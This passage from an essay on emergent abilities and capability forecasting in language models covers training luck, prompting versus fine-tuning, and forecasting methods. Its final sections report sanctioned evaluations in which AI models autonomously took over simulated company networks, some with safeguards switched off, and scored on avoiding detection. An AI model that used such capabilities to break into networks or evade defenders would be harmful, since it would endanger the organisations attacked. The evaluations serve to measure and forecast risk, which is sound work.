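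Wang and Heckel also tried preparing the models with almost no training data. Each model is first trained on a single problem with a known answer. It is then trained on the test questions without their answers, and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. Before this preparation, variants of a 7-billion-parameter model that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, although models trained on the output of a stronger model kept some advantage. This supports the view that fine-tuning often brings out an ability the base model already has. The experiment covered only two model sizes, so it can't show whether the emergence point also moves.

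In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared base models with post-trained models in a much larger sample, using results for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. Base models with more pretraining compute quite often scored lower than those with less, but the best post-trained scores rose with compute along a smooth S-shaped curve. Base models were already close to the best post-trained scores on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on hard mathematics and on following instructions.

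The comparison favours post-training, so it is weaker support than it looks for the idea that prompted scores are more erratic. Zhang and colleagues compared individual base models with a curve fitted to the top 2% of post-trained scores at each level of compute. That curve would look smooth even if individual post-trained models were as erratic as base models, because a poor result at one size drops out of the top 2%. They also fitted a formula that cannot fall as compute rises. A fair test of scatter would fine-tune each base model once, in the same way, and compare the base and fine-tuned scores, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did.

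## How prompts and training luck can produce a jump

A curve can jump because one training run was luckier than the next, or because a prompt leaves the model to work out things that fine-tuning would have taught it. So the later start and wider scatter of few-shot scores don't necessarily come from a sudden change in the underlying ability.

### One training run per size

Most scaling curves use a single training run at each model size, because large runs cost too much to repeat. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports an experiment in which small networks were trained to add numbers, with 200 random seeds at each size. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so a network needed a method that also worked on longer numbers. At many sizes, the scores split into a low group and a high group. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high,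 while the share of networks scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually.

A gradual change in the chance of success can look like a jump in scores. Suppose every run either fails and scores 5% or succeeds and scores 80%, and model size affects only the chance of success.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.5% |
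| 2 | 30% | 27.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 42.5% |
| 8 | 70% | 57.5% |
| 16 | 90% | 72.5% |

The average rises by exactly 15 points per doubling, but someone who trains one model of each size sees only scores of 5 and 80. Multiplying the chances shows that 57% of such series would jump once and never drop, and the jump could come at any of the four steps. Another 41% would drop at least once, and the remaining 2% would be flat. Even with ten models per size, the average would still have a standard error of about 12 points in the middle of the range.

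In real experiments, successful runs also improve with size, so a series that stays in one group can rise smoothly. The researchers found both abrupt and smooth curves in a second task, counting, using 250 seeds. With the same data and settings, seed 93 gave the most abrupt curve and seed 205 the most linear one. A seed number's effect doesn't carry over meaningfully from one model size to another, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

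Training luck doesn't explain all of these results. No one-layer network could count to the test length at any width tested, although nearly all of them counted perfectly at training lengths. In the addition task, high scores first appeared abruptly at three layers. A task can therefore require a minimum network size that is well below the size at which most runs succeed.

### Whether more training removes the luck

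All these networks were trained on the task itself, so the results show that luck can make trained abilities jump, but they aren't evidence that prompted abilities jump more. Luck could explain the difference between prompting and fine-tuning only if fine-tuning could make unlucky models succeed where prompting couldn't.

A test on real language models gives some support for this. Researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the weights in their last attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They then retrained the models on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero because they didn't give valid answers. At 10%, its runs split between scores near zero and scores at or above the 25% expected from guessing. At 20% or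 more, all its runs scored around or above 25%. The larger model's runs already did so at 10%.

More task data therefore removed the split. Fine-tuning might even out the differences between lucky and unlucky pretraining runs in the same way, which would make fine-tuned curves smoother than prompted ones. But the experiment only roughly imitates separate pretraining runs, because the 80 copies shared most of their starting weights.

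Extra data doesn't always help. In another test, small networks learned to turn statements into questions. "The dog that can swim will bark" should become "Will the dog that can swim bark?", but a network can instead learn to move whichever auxiliary verb comes first. The question examples fitted both rules. The researchers varied how strongly the other training sentences favoured the right rule, and some networks learned the wrong one even when all of those sentences favoured the right one. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%, so in this test the larger networks' scores varied more.

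### Jumps that repeat from run to run

A jump can also come at the same point in every run. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 pretraining runs, with models of up to about 6 billion parameters. A token's loss typically stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short stretch and settled at a lower level. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token i:

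$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{after}} + \frac{\Delta_i}{1 + e^{\lambda_i(a - \tau_i)}}$$

Here a is the number of training steps, the amount of data or the model's compute per token, depending on the experiment. The drop has size Δ and sharpness λ, and is centred at τ, the token's learning time.

The drops had much the same shape whether they came early or late. The main difference between tokens was in their learning times, with many early ones and progressively fewer late ones. If p(τ) is the distribution of learning times and g is the typical rate of loss reduction around a drop, the average loss falls at the rate

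$$-\frac{dL}{da} \approx \int p(\tau)\, g(a-\tau)\, d\tau$$

The rate follows a smooth power law because p(τ) does, and it closely matched the measured fall in loss on all three axes. This supports Ganguli and colleagues' argument that a smooth average can hide jumps. Performance on a task could jump if it depends on a few tokens with similar learning times, but should improve gradually if it depends on tokens with widely spread learning times. However, Wang and colleagues measured loss, not task scores, so this account of how tasks improve is an inference from the token results.

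Code was learned later, on average, than any other type of text. It also had the sharpest drops, though its median sharpness was only 14% above the overall median. Tokens predictable only from a long stretch of earlier text were also learned late. Worked examples may lie hundreds of tokens before the answer, so this could be one reason few-shot ability starts late.

The drops are similarly wide in training steps, so abilities that appear later would look steeper on a logarithmic axis. A drop between steps 8,000 and 12,000 spans 0.58 doublings of training, while one between steps 98,000 and 102,000 spans only 0.06. Assuming equal slopes per nat of loss leads to the opposite conclusion, and it remains open which assumption describes few-shot scores better.

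Wang and colleagues show example tokens whose drops occur at nearly the same point in three runs with different seeds. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives luck a larger role, but the two studies mostly measured different things. Wang and colleagues tested models on text similar to the models' training data, and *Random Scaling* also found a single, smooth group of scores when it measured pretraining loss. Its scores split into separate groups when a test went beyond the training data, or when a small model had little data from which to learn the answer format.

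In an experiment on synthetic data, Wang and colleagues raised the share of targeted training examples by 10 percentage points. The network learned most test examples earlier, but its peak rate of learning hardly changed. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning similarly moves the point of emergence to weaker models.

### What a prompt leaves to the model

Prompting adds its own difficulty, even if a skill grows steadily and every training run is typical. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that contains 1 + 3 = 5 and 7 + 12 = 20, followed by 8 + 3 for the model to complete. The right answer is 12 because the hidden rule is to add one to each sum, so a model that adds perfectly will still fail if it misses the rule.

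Let s be the chance that a model has the skill a question needs, and q the chance that it infers the task from the prompt. If the two are independent, the prompted score is s times q. Fine-tuning brings q close to 1. The percentages below are invented.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Skill, s | Infers the task, q | Prompted score | Fine-tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
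| 2 | 40% | 35% | 14% | 40% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 36% | 60% |
| 8 | 80% | 85% | 68% | 80% |

Both s and q rise linearly, but the prompted score starts near zero and curves upwards. Its slope ratio is 1.9, compared with 1 for the fine-tuned score. In the last doubling, the prompted score gains 32 points, compared with 20 for the fine-tuned score.

How much q depends on size seems to vary with what the examples must convey. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the answers in worked examples with random ones barely lowered scores on classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible answers, the kind of input and the layout. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes recognising a familiar task from learning a new rule, such as which arbitrary symbol stands for a positive review. Models with only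 350 million parameters could recognise tasks almost as well as larger ones. But larger models were better at learning new rules, and only they benefited from extra examples. The upward bend should therefore be strongest on tasks with unfamiliar rules.

Small models can do worse with examples in the prompt. *Small Language Models* (2024) reports that five examples raised scores by an average of 2.1% across eight tasks, but larger models gained more and some of the smallest scored lower.

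The answer format can also delay the rise in scores. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested the same abilities in easier and more demanding formats. For grammar, the easier format compared the probabilities a model gives to a correct and an incorrect sentence, while the demanding one showed the model both sentences and asked for the number of the better one. Demanding formats lowered scores, most of all for models that were small or had little training. Since this gap shrinks as models grow, scores must rise faster in the demanding format than in the easier one.

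Fine-tuning teaches a model the format and how common each answer is. Suppose "yes" is correct for 70% of the questions in a test and a model understands none of them. After fine-tuning, it can score 70% by always answering "yes". If it is prompted instead, and the examples in the prompt happen to make it answer "no" 80% of the time, it will score about 38%. Prompted scores can therefore vary widely below the emergence point without any difference in ability.

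The choice of examples can also cause large differences in scores above chance, as it did on MBPP. If a prompt works only in models above a certain size, a tester who uses it for every model will see a jump at that size. With another prompt, the jump could come at a different size. Averaging over many prompts would give a more gradual curve. Prompt luck takes much less compute to measure than training luck, because it doesn't require training new models.

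### Emergence as in-context learning

Lu and others argued in a 2024 study that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, accounts for most supposedly emergent abilities. They tested four model families, GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon, on 22 tasks, and tried to separate the effects of worked examples from those of instruction tuning. According to Berti and colleagues, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks when given no examples. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which relies on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests formal knowledge of language.

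Bonial and colleagues report that the tasks instruction-tuned models could do without examples overlapped strongly with those that models could do when given examples. Lu and others therefore suggested that instruction tuning lets a model use in-context learning without seeing examples. On this view, in-context learning strengthens with scale until it is good enough for a particular task, and the score on that task then jumps.

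Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych followed this up in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) by instruction-tuning 90 models. The tuned models' scores without examples correlated significantly with their base models' few-shot scores. This fits a shared mechanism, but the correlation could also arise because some tasks are harder than others for both kinds of model. The main models had only 7 or 13 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show where jumps occur.

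The main objection is that explaining a jump by in-context learning doesn't make it any less emergent. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that every network needs an input to do anything, so an ability that depends on a particular kind of prompt still belongs to the model. He also finds it unclear what Lu and others would accept as "truly" emergent, which is a fair criticism of their wording. Forecasters still have to predict jumps caused by stronger in-context learning. The in-context learning explanation matters more for the comparison with fine-tuning, which can replace part of what a model would otherwise have to learn from the prompt.

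Berti and colleagues object that much stronger models have appeared since. This objection is less persuasive because the models they list have had extensive post-training, so their scores don't show what base models can do without examples. Stronger evidence against the theory is that giving models five examples instead of none didn't meaningfully move the emergence point on MMLU. If the rise depended on learning from examples, removing them should have delayed it.

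### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Start of the few-shot rise | Steepness | Scatter | Experiment to isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in pretraining | Varies between repeat runs | Single runs jump, the average rises gradually | Runs split into groups near the threshold | Pretrain many seeds per size, then prompt and fine-tune each model |
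| Short bursts of learning | Same in every run | Steep on narrow tasks, gradual on broad ones | Small between seeds | Compare token learning times with task scores in repeat runs |
| Inferring the task | Later than after fine-tuning | Steeper, as skill and inference improve together | Largest on unfamiliar tasks | Use correct, random and arbitrary labels at every size |
| Answer format | Later in demanding formats | Steeper while the format gap closes | Large between families with different training data | Fine-tune on the format alone, with random answers |
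| Choice of examples | Varies between prompts | One prompt can jump, the average rises gradually | Large between prompts, absent after fine-tuning | Test many prompts on each model |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, which comes close to testing the effect of format alone. But the questions had correct answers, so the models could also have learned some of the subject matter. Fine-tuning on the same questions with random answers would teach the layout without the subject matter. If the emergence point still moved as far, format would be enough to explain the shift.

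Training luck is the hardest explanation to test because it means repeating pretraining, though researchers could start with small models. They could then fine-tune the runs that fail when prompted. If those runs catch up with the successful ones, luck in pretraining could explain why few-shot scores vary more than fine-tuned scores. If they still lag behind, luck makes both the few-shot and fine-tuned curves uneven, and something else must explain why few-shot scores vary more.

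## What jumps do to forecasts

How well anyone can forecast a new ability depends largely on whether the ability shows any sign of itself before it arrives.

### The argument over extending trends

Steinhardt uses "emergence" more broadly than benchmark researchers do, for any qualitative change in behaviour that comes from increasing a quantity. He expects some new behaviours to appear quite suddenly, as GPT-3's arithmetic did within a 30-fold increase in model size. His main concern is that institutions will respond too late. From only a few past examples, he estimates that a new capability takes between six months and five years to go from its first signs to widespread use. Institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology, so even five years may be too short. He therefore wants people to plan a decade ahead.

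Some critics use extrapolation to argue against extrapolation. If trends have been breaking increasingly often, extending that pattern predicts that forecasts based on trends will fail more often. But this argument depends on how people count breaks. Recent breaks are easier to remember, and a list of breaks leaves out the trends that held.

Another objection is that even a correct forecast of the next model's loss isn't enough to predict whether the model will be able to multiply large numbers, write a working game or break into a computer.

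Defenders of extrapolation reply that researchers also measure performance on individual tasks, so forecasters can extend those curves instead. They add that a jump is often a steep but continuous curve that developers have sampled at only a few model sizes. This is probably true of many published jumps, but it isn't very reassuring, because a developer who increases compute in large steps can go from the bottom of such a curve to the top without training a model in between.

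A simple calculation shows how the size of the steps affects the warning. Suppose the log-odds of success rise by k with each doubling of compute, and call the stretch between 5% and 50% the warning zone. Its width in doublings is

$$w = \frac{\ln 19}{k} \approx \frac{2.9}{k}$$

If each new model is s doublings larger than the last, and the zone could begin anywhere, the chance that at least one model falls inside it is w/s, or 100% if w exceeds s. With k = 1, a developer who doubles compute each time will always train at least two models in the zone. The chance of training at least one is 89% with tenfold steps and 44% with hundredfold steps. GPT-3's two-digit addition rose faster, with a k of about 2.3 between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. At that rate, tenfold steps would give a warning only 38% of the time.

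### Forecasting an ability that has already appeared

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's score on part of HumanEval from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute, which shows how far extrapolation can reach under good conditions. Even very small models can solve some HumanEval problems, so OpenAI was extending an improvement that had already begun and did not have to predict when it would start.

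Many tasks are less cooperative. Lourie and colleagues went back to 46 tasks on which another group had tested a series of models. They checked how closely the scores y followed

$$y = a e^{cx} + b$$

where x measures a model's error on held-out text, and a, b and c are constants fitted for each task. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or suddenly broke through.

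A formula can fit existing models closely and still fail on the next one, so the 39% is not a success rate for forecasts. The share also depends on the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those of a second group. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one set of results but followed a clean trend in the other. BoolQ scores seemed to have no trend in the second set because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A task without a visible trend may therefore have one outside the range researchers have tested.

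A more flexible method can forecast better than a fixed formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used data from 144 pretraining runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters to train a small neural network that forecasts language models' scores. For each new run, the network takes the model's accuracy over the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens in a sample of text, and forecasts accuracy for the rest of the run.

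In Hu and colleagues' test on 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points. Logistic scaling laws, which fit an S-shaped curve between loss and accuracy for each task, had an average error of 3.56 points. They did worse even though Hu and colleagues gave them the model's true later losses, which a real forecaster would have to estimate. About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed formula with a network that used the earlier accuracies, and the rest came from the token probabilities.

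The results for individual tasks show why a low average error can be misleading. The middle columns give the errors of two simpler methods.

| Task | Always forecasting the training average | Logistic law | Neural forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 points | 4.0 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 1.9 points |
| MMLU | 3.9 points | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |
| BoolQ | 7.0 points | 6.5 points | 5.3 points |

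On MMLU, even the crudest forecasting method was off by less than 4 points, so the scores can't have moved much. A score that stays near chance is easy to forecast until it starts to rise. Large misses can also have little effect on the average error, since missing a 40-point jump on one of 66 tasks would add only 0.6 points to it.

The forecaster's 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual results, so its uncertainty estimates were nearly right. It also picked the better of two training runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws. Both strengths matter for planning, but the forecaster covers only classification tasks, where a model chooses between given answers. Performance on tasks such as writing a program or carrying out a long series of actions may scale differently.

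Zhang and colleagues tested whether their curve, meant to lie above 98% of post-trained models' scores, stays valid as training methods change. For each benchmark, they fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, usually about three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept raising the top scores reached with the same compute.

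This test used only the range of compute that both periods covered, so it shows that an existing relationship can hold for a few months, but not that the curve would correctly forecast a larger model. A single cutoff for all models, which ignores compute, also worked better than one might expect. Its average calibration error on later models was 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

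### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Before an ability appears, scores contain much less information. If a model fails all 500 problems in a test, its true success rate is probably below 0.6%, but the result shows little else. The next model might score zero again or solve half the problems.

The few forecasts with measured results differ greatly in what their makers already knew:

| Forecast | Evidence available beforehand | How far ahead |
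|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on part of HumanEval | Small models already solved some problems | Up to 1,000 times the compute |
| Hu and colleagues, 66 tasks | Accuracy over the first fifth of the same run | Up to 5 times the compute |
| Zhang and colleagues, six benchmarks | Earlier models with similar compute | About three months, with no increase in compute |
| Snell and colleagues, four tasks | Prompted scores at chance, fine-tuned scores above it | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |

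Only the last row concerns an ability that had not yet appeared under prompting. The method used there could forecast ahead by a factor of about 4 at best, compared with 1,000 for GPT-4's coding. The tasks and tests differ, so the two factors aren't exactly comparable, but the gap suggests that predicting where a rise will begin is much harder than extrapolating one already under way.

Drawing more answers is an inexpensive way to detect an ability earlier. If a model fails 300 times in a row, testers can rule out a success rate much above 1%, and after 3,000 failures they can rule out one much above 0.1%. If the log-odds of success rise by 1 per doubling of compute, models reach 0.1% about 2.3 doublings before they reach 1%. Drawing ten times as many answers would therefore reveal the ability in a model with about a fifth of the compute. This works only if a computer can mark the answers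 and success doesn't depend on something that smaller models lack entirely.

### How many months fine-tuning can buy

Fine-tuning can give an earlier warning because it moves the start of the rise to weaker models. Its lead is a ratio of compute, though, and a policymaker needs to know how long it lasts. If the compute used for the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year, a lead of R times the compute lasts

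$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

The growth rate depends on budgets and the supply of chips, so the table uses three possible values. The tenfold column also applies if compute grows fivefold and training methods become twice as efficient each year.

| Task and lead from the emergence-law experiments | Threefold growth a year | Fivefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 4.3× | 16 months | 11 months | 8 months |
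| GSM8K, 3.9× | 15 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| CoLA, 2.3× | 9 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| CommonsenseQA, 1.9× | 7 months | 5 months | 3 months |

These leads apply to someone who can fine-tune the newest model as soon as its pretraining ends. An outside researcher who had to wait six months for its release would keep about five months of an 11-month lead.

The date would also be uncertain. Snell and colleagues set an error limit that can allow a 2.6-fold error in model size. If the amount of training text stays the same, the error in compute is just as large, which equals about seven months if compute grows fivefold a year. A forecast of an ability 11 months ahead could therefore be wrong by seven months and still count as a success.

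A rise in fine-tuned scores could give a longer but less precise warning. At fivefold growth a year, the 23-fold shift that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU would correspond to almost two years. But the early rise shows only that training can produce the ability. Without something like the emergence law, forecasters can't tell when prompting alone will be enough.

For dangerous abilities, the fine-tuned score can matter more than the prompted one. If anyone can download a model and fine-tune it to do something harmful, the danger already exists, even if the original model scores zero when prompted. The fine-tuned score then measures present risk as well as providing a warning about later models.

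### When the warning fails

Fine-tuning needs examples of the task. The emergence-law experiments used benchmarks with ready-made questions and answers, but large sets of worked solutions don't exist for problems that people have rarely or never solved. A developer could fine-tune on an easier version, but the point at which performance starts to rise might then depend on how closely that version resembles the real task.

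The warning can also fail when the hard part is combining skills. Because errors compound over many steps, tests of the separate skills may show only a modest gain just as the complete ability appears. Fine-tuning may even hide progress in combining skills. When Qiu and colleagues tested PaLM on new combinations in geography questions, prompted scores rose with model size while fine-tuned scores barely changed.

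New training methods cause a different problem by changing the relationship the forecast depends on. For example, the APPS forecast for LLaMA 2 did not apply to the much smaller Codex, which had trained heavily on code. Zhang and colleagues note that if a new kind of training recipe appeared, later models in their data would score above the old curve. Such scores would reveal the problem only after the forecast had failed.

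False alarms are possible too, because a small model may have learned the skill from a large fine-tuning set and not from pretraining.

### A network that suddenly fell

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives a practical example from the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for models to attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run without human help, but OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over.

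The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range to last much longer, so the result surprised the people best placed to forecast it.

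Twelve successes in a row suggest a true success rate above about 78%, but only under the conditions of the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards.

We can't tell from this jump whether few-shot abilities rise abruptly with scale, because the three models are successive products rather than different sizes of one family, and developers train such products extensively after pretraining. The score is also all-or-nothing, so it doesn't measure how far GPT-5.6 Sol got.

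### Signs in partial progress

The AI Security Institute got more informative scores from an easier range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

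Judged by complete attacks, success went from zero to 30%. The step counts make this much less surprising. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that a model completes each with probability p, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. The average number of completed steps is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{32} p^k = \frac{p(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

An average of 16 steps corresponds to a p of about 95.3%, which gives a 22% chance of finishing all 32 steps. A model with that chance would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. An average of 22 steps corresponds to a p of 97.6% and a 46% chance of finishing. That is somewhat higher than Mythos Preview's 3 in 10, but compatible with it given so few attempts.

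The steps of a real attack vary in difficulty, so these percentages are only rough. Still, someone who knew Opus 4.6's average could have expected a complete attack soon, perhaps even from the same model with more attempts. In a later comparison of step counts, the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older.

Giving an existing model much more compute than usual at test time may also show some of what its successor will do with a normal amount. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of test-time compute, with no sign of levelling off.

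Zero Energy is harder to score in this way because it has no planned route through the network, and different models may find different routes. The Last Ones does have a planned route, so testers could count how many of its steps a model completed. In Zero Energy, testers could still record how many machines or accounts a model gained control of. GPT-5.6 Sol's progress on such a measure would be the most direct evidence of a warning, if testers had measured it before the newer models arrived.

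Other tests did show that GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the necessary skills. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the model solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once. The model also solved all 22 medium and hard tests of individual skills, but only 19 of 197 challenges in a harder collection, FrontierCyber.

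Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports fairly small gaps between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on individual skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85%, and 52% on avoiding detection, compared with 51%.

These results would have justified a general warning, since a model with strong individual skills that can finish most long scenarios may be close to completing a harder attack, but they would not have shown when. Tests of individual skills are also least useful when scores are near the maximum. If an attack needs 32 steps, a success rate of 94% per step gives a 14% chance of completing it, 99% gives 72%, and 99.9% gives 97%. A small test can't distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

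The results also depend on what testers mean by a hardened target. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, although the same model completed Zero Energy. The institute's network had strong defences, but nobody was trying to stop the attack. Neither result alone would be a safe basis for forecasting attacks on real companies.

OpenAI issued its own warning before Astra's release. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber risk, but after preliminary tests of Astra, it said it could not rule out "Critical", the highest level. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The warning was correct and came before the institute's result. But because OpenAI based it on tests of Astra itself, it gave people time before the release only after the model already had the ability.

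### Ahead of the trend by months

A model that jumps on one test may depart less from the trend across many tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. Most of them measure how well a model exploits software flaws. Scores on the index had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

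A forecaster who extended the line would therefore have expected Mythos Preview's level of skill around November, but it came in April. That error is serious for anyone who needed those months to repair software, but it is far smaller than one might guess from the jump from no complete attacks to some. If compute grows fivefold a year, it is also about as large as the error in compute that Snell and colleagues allowed when counting a prediction as successful.

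The seven-month figure depends partly on which tests went into the index and which version of Mythos Preview was tested. On several older benchmarks, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum and were hard to tell apart, while newer benchmarks showed a large gap. An early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger.

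Epoch AI could not establish how large an advance Mythos Preview was in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for flaws, so the increase could reflect more searching as well as a better model. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software.

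Even an accurate forecast of the index would not be enough to predict which network a model will be able to break into next. Epoch AI had to leave out one such result, Mythos Preview's completion of the institute's industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute had published the number of complete attacks but not the model's average progress, so Epoch AI could not place the result on the same scale as the others.
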